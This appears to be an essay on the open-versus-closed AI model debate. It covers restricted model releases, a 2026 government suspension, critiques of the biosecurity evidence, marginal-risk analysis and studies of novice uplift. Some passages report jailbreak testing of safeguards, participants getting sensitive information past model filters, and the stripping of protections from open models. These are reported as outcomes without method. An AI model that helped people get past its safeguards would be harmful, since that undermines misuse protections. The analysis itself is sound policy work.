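Companies have gone further in restricting who can use their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. On 9 June it released a newer model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but filters sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking filters, went to the earlier partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI similarly gave unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

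This is a form of staged release in which Anthropic varied the audience and the safeguards instead of the model's size. Anthropic spent months strengthening its safeguards before it would offer this level of ability to the public, and even then it made the filters deliberately strict, so publishing the weights would invite misuse and clearly fail the report's test. Axios reported that in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to write attack code for a Windows flaw that had already been disclosed.

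These programmes offer more to defenders than to independent critics of the company. Anthropic planned to expand them in consultation with the US government, but in June it had no clear timetable for a broader scheme open to vetted users. Outsiders did test Fable 5's safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests), but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Hosting a model does not keep its abilities entirely private, because rivals can train their own models on its answers. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this.

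Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, and argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure organisations use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) records that access returned the next day.

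The episode shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. It also shows that a government may make that decision, and that every user then loses access whether or not the government's worry is justified. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts in principle that governments should block dangerous models. Two days before the order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted his view that unsafe releases should be "blocked or reversed". But his company said the order had not followed a transparent and fair legal process.

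Users abroad had particular reason to worry. The European Union had gained access to Mythos earlier in June, after weeks of talks, according to *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US ‘national security’ order* (2026). A spokesman for the European Commission said the suspension underlined "Europe's need for technological sovereignty". If Europeans had been running a downloaded model on their own computers, the order could not have cut off their access.

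## How open-source advocates answered

The most detailed direct attack on the GovAI report focused on its evidence of danger rather than its proposed substitutes for openness. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a long post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous author 1a3orn followed every citation in the report about biological weapons and found no experiment comparing a chatbot with ordinary web search.

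### The evidence on biological weapons

1a3orn proposed two tests for anyone who wants to restrict open models because of bioterrorism. The first, the "Principle of Substitution", is whether a model gives people information they could not easily get elsewhere. A chatbot that explains gunpowder adds no danger, because an encyclopedia explains it too. The second, the "Blocker Principle", is whether missing information is what holds attackers back. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. If knowledge is only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model that supplies all of it removes only that 0.1%.

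Anyone whose argument passed both tests would still have to weigh the benefits of open models against the harm. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and 1a3orn thought that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, they could be worth having even if they led to a hundred such attacks.

The report's sources did badly on these tests. One was OpenAI's account of a tester using GPT-4 to find and order a new molecule. The tester had connected the model to four specialised tools, and the molecule resembled a cancer drug. Another was Anthropic's warning about its own models, based on more than 150 hours of expert questioning. Anthropic published its conclusion without the data, which 1a3orn called "more than zero evidence" but not a sound basis for policy.

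That left one experiment, which Seger and colleagues cite twice. In it, three groups of students without advanced scientific training tried to find out from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. No group used a search engine instead, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbots made any difference. A follow-up with Llama 2, published that autumn, also lacked a search-engine group.

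1a3orn also noticed that Open Philanthropy had funded GovAI and several of the groups whose work it cited. The foundation may have wanted an honest answer and got badly designed studies, or it may have paid for citations to support a conclusion it already held. Commenters replied that the foundation gives its grantees a lot of freedom. They added that it had also funded the institute behind a paper 1a3orn used to support the other side, which argued that developing a weapon is much harder than learning how one works. The funding is a reason to check the studies carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether chatbots help attackers.

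### What each side conceded

A co-author of the GovAI report replied that the post contained "valid criticism" of the biology literature the report cited and of how strongly the report put its case. An author of the Llama 2 experiment conceded that a comparison with web search would have made the experiment more rigorous, and that the experiment did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts.

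The same person still expected future models to raise it, because a language model can work as a cheap tutor who answers follow-up questions, which a library can't do. One could ask sceptics whether they would also bet that language models will have almost no effect on drug research over the next decade. This is a good reply to the cancer example, because a model with enough knowledge of biology to speed up cures probably has enough to help with harm.

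1a3orn also argued that most of what a would-be attacker would ask an AI tutor is innocent laboratory advice, which closed models give too. If that advice is dangerous, restricting only open models will not remove the danger.

Someone who worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity group, added that researchers in the field often hold evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws passed based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in the reasoning they make public, and should pay trusted critics to work with them. Secrecy does not excuse the missing comparison, though, because researchers can publish how much a chatbot helped without publishing its answers, as two teams later did.

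Other commenters pointed out that Seger and colleagues had never claimed existing models were too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but added that the report was unclear about which kind it was about.

### Does the report seek a ban?

*Propaganda or Science* describes the GovAI report as an argument that "we should ban powerful open source LLMs" (large language models). Seger and colleagues' recommendation is milder. They want developers to consider "a default policy" of releasing a model without open-sourcing it if it poses significant threats that its benefits do not outweigh. They summarize their approach as "make open-source decisions with care".

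The report also offers governments options beyond advice, including licensing and rules on when a developer may open a model. A government with that power could refuse to allow a release, which would amount to a ban on opening that model. The report therefore supports giving governments the power to forbid particular releases, but it does not call for banning powerful open models as a class.

The report is less clear about timing. Its "prudent to assume" passage about the next generation of models is compatible with the disclaimer of predictions in footnote 30, because people can take precautions against something without predicting it, as they do when they insure their houses against fire. But the report comes very close to a forecast in another footnote, which calls it "prudent to expect" that models at the third of Anthropic's safety levels will begin to appear in the near future. Anthropic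 assigns that level to models that show some ability to act on their own, or that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

1a3orn noticed that footnote 30, read literally, means only that developers should not open-source a model whose risks outweigh its benefits, which nobody disputes, yet the report recommends that governments and standards bodies start work soon. That recommendation makes sense only if such models may be close.

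The phrase "at least initially" did not reassure 1a3orn either. 1a3orn would have worried much less about rules that loosened as evidence came in, but expected regulators to tighten them instead. The report has no real answer to this objection because it sets no test for when a withheld model has become safe to open.

### Marginal risk

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea behind the substitution test into a general method for assessing marginal risk. An analysis of any one kind of misuse should go through six steps:

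1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk that remains once those defences are taken into account.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new defences.
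6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The six included the GovAI report, which they assessed on cyberattacks. They stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk.

In one of their two examples, software that finds security holes automatically, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. In the other, sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable because open image models can be adapted to depict a particular person and run on ordinary laptops, and plausible defences are hard to find. They also cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase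 people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet.

Peter Cihon of GitHub and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, whom Seger and colleagues thank for comments, are among this paper's 25 authors. They evidently gave feedback on the report without agreeing with it. Several other co-authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so readers who discount Anthropic's warnings because it sells closed models have reason to discount this paper somewhat too.

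Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and can't assess dangers nobody has thought of. They also leave out the possibility of an AI takeover.

The deeper disagreement with the GovAI report is over the burden of proof. A lack of good studies does not show the marginal risk is low. Seger and colleagues argue from precaution and think an irreversible decision should carry a heavier burden. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added risk before policymakers act. Both can be right about the evidence available in 2024 and still disagree about what to do.

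*To open-source or to not open-source* (2023), a friendlier direct reply, called the report's recommendations modest and reasonable, but its author was unsure whether the most extreme risks came from opening models or from building and deploying ever more capable ones. If the risks come mainly from building the models, keeping them closed offers less protection than it seems to.

### The wider defence of openness

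Other advocates were responding to broader support for restriction. Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened on 1 November 2023. The statement does not name the GovAI report. Its signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said that people can abuse closed ones too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison". More than 1,800 people eventually signed, including Biderman and Meta's Yann LeCun.

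The statement mainly opposed the idea that tight corporate control of AI is the only way to protect society. Seger and colleagues do not hold that view, and they recommend outside audits and public oversight of the companies. The two sides disagreed more directly about licensing. In Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), published a week later, two of the signatories cited a warning by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that licensing language models would concentrate the industry further and might make the risks worse. Seger and colleagues list licensing as an option, though they share some of that worry.

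Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, made the fullest general case for openness. They divide the future into a near term of early use, a middle term of wide adoption and a long term that begins with a dramatic advance in ability. They conclude that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks in all three. They count the inability to recall a model, or to force users to update it, as a net negative, but think the gains in research, innovation and access are larger.

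Open-source advocates would regulate the misuse of models but not their development. Developers would not be liable for what others did with their models unless they had designed the models to encourage misuse. Seger and colleagues, by contrast, consider holding developers liable for harm they could have foreseen. A rule that punishes only users will not compensate victims if the user is anonymous, dead or has no money, and it gives the developer no reason to take care.

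The long-term part of the case is the weakest. Eiras and colleagues call the debate about human-level AI "highly speculative", then argue that open-sourcing such systems would lower the risk of human extinction, because more people could work on making them safe and no single group would hold all the power. They may be right, but their prediction is as uncertain as the predictions of catastrophe they doubt.

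### What novices could do with AI

Neither side had good experiments in 2023. Two studies published in February 2026 made the missing comparison with the internet, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on difficult computer-based biology problems. Some used only the internet, and others could also use several leading AI models. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

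In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 novices working in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, which was not a significant difference. Participants with AI tended to get further before failing, and a pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hurt performance, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

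1a3orn's two tests help reconcile the results. On substitution, Zhang and colleagues' results strongly support the GovAI report, because the internet was a poor substitute for a chatbot, at least on written and computer-based problems. On the other test, Hong and colleagues' results give 1a3orn some support. Better information did not enable many novices to do the work, which suggests that a lack of practical skill was holding them back. Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, an obstacle that may shrink as models improve.

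The laboratory trial had only nine completions, so it could easily have missed a real effect, and the models in both studies were more than a year old by late 2026. The studies therefore don't establish how much today's models would help a novice, let alone someone with laboratory training.

Anthropic's 2023 forecast of serious risk within two or three years looks better than its critics expected, but it is not confirmed. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials found a notable benefit to novices planning to acquire biological weapons, and that this result contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level in 2025. But they say earlier trials of this kind were extremely small, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants.

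Neither experiment measured the marginal risk of publishing weights, which would require comparing open models with closed ones that have their safeguards on. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which hints that the gap in risk between open and closed models may be smaller than the GovAI report implies. Stricter filters, like those Anthropic put on Fable 5 in 2026, would widen the gap again, because users can strip such protections from an open model.

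### Chinese models and American policy

Chinese companies' open releases have made it less useful for a single developer to withhold a model. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model, in January 2025, and others such as Z.AI also release capable open models. Under the offence-defence framework, an American company that withholds a model when a similar one is free to download gives up the benefits of release but prevents little misuse, because attackers would have obtained the ability anyway.

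This weakens the report's advice to individual developers much more than its account of the danger. Like any other open model, R1 cannot be recalled. A company well ahead of its rivals can still gain time by keeping its weights private, perhaps 6 to 12 months if the estimates of how far open models trail closed ones are right. That is enough time to patch a lot of software, but hardly enough to build defences against a new disease.

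Under the marginal-risk framework, once a comparable open model exists, the next release adds little risk, and so does the one after it. Each developer can therefore pass the test even as their releases together make dangerous abilities freely available. Only an agreement covering several companies and countries could address this problem, and the GovAI report does not recommend one.

The American government chose to wait for evidence. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open models, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took it on. Advocates of openness argued their case that winter. *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists the GovAI report among its references, and Stanford HAI said in a brief that policy should support open models. In March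 2024 GitHub (2024), which hosts much of the world's open-source code, welcomed the inquiry as a way to gather evidence and decide whether any policy was needed. In a joint letter, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, urged "great caution" over any regulation of open releases.

The NTIA's July 2024 report largely agreed with open-source advocates. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions now or to rule them out permanently, and it advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. This position is compatible with the GovAI report's conclusion that some future models may be too risky to open-source.

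President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models and left developers to decide whether to release them. The government did intervene in June 2026, but its order concerned Anthropic's hosted models, not open ones.
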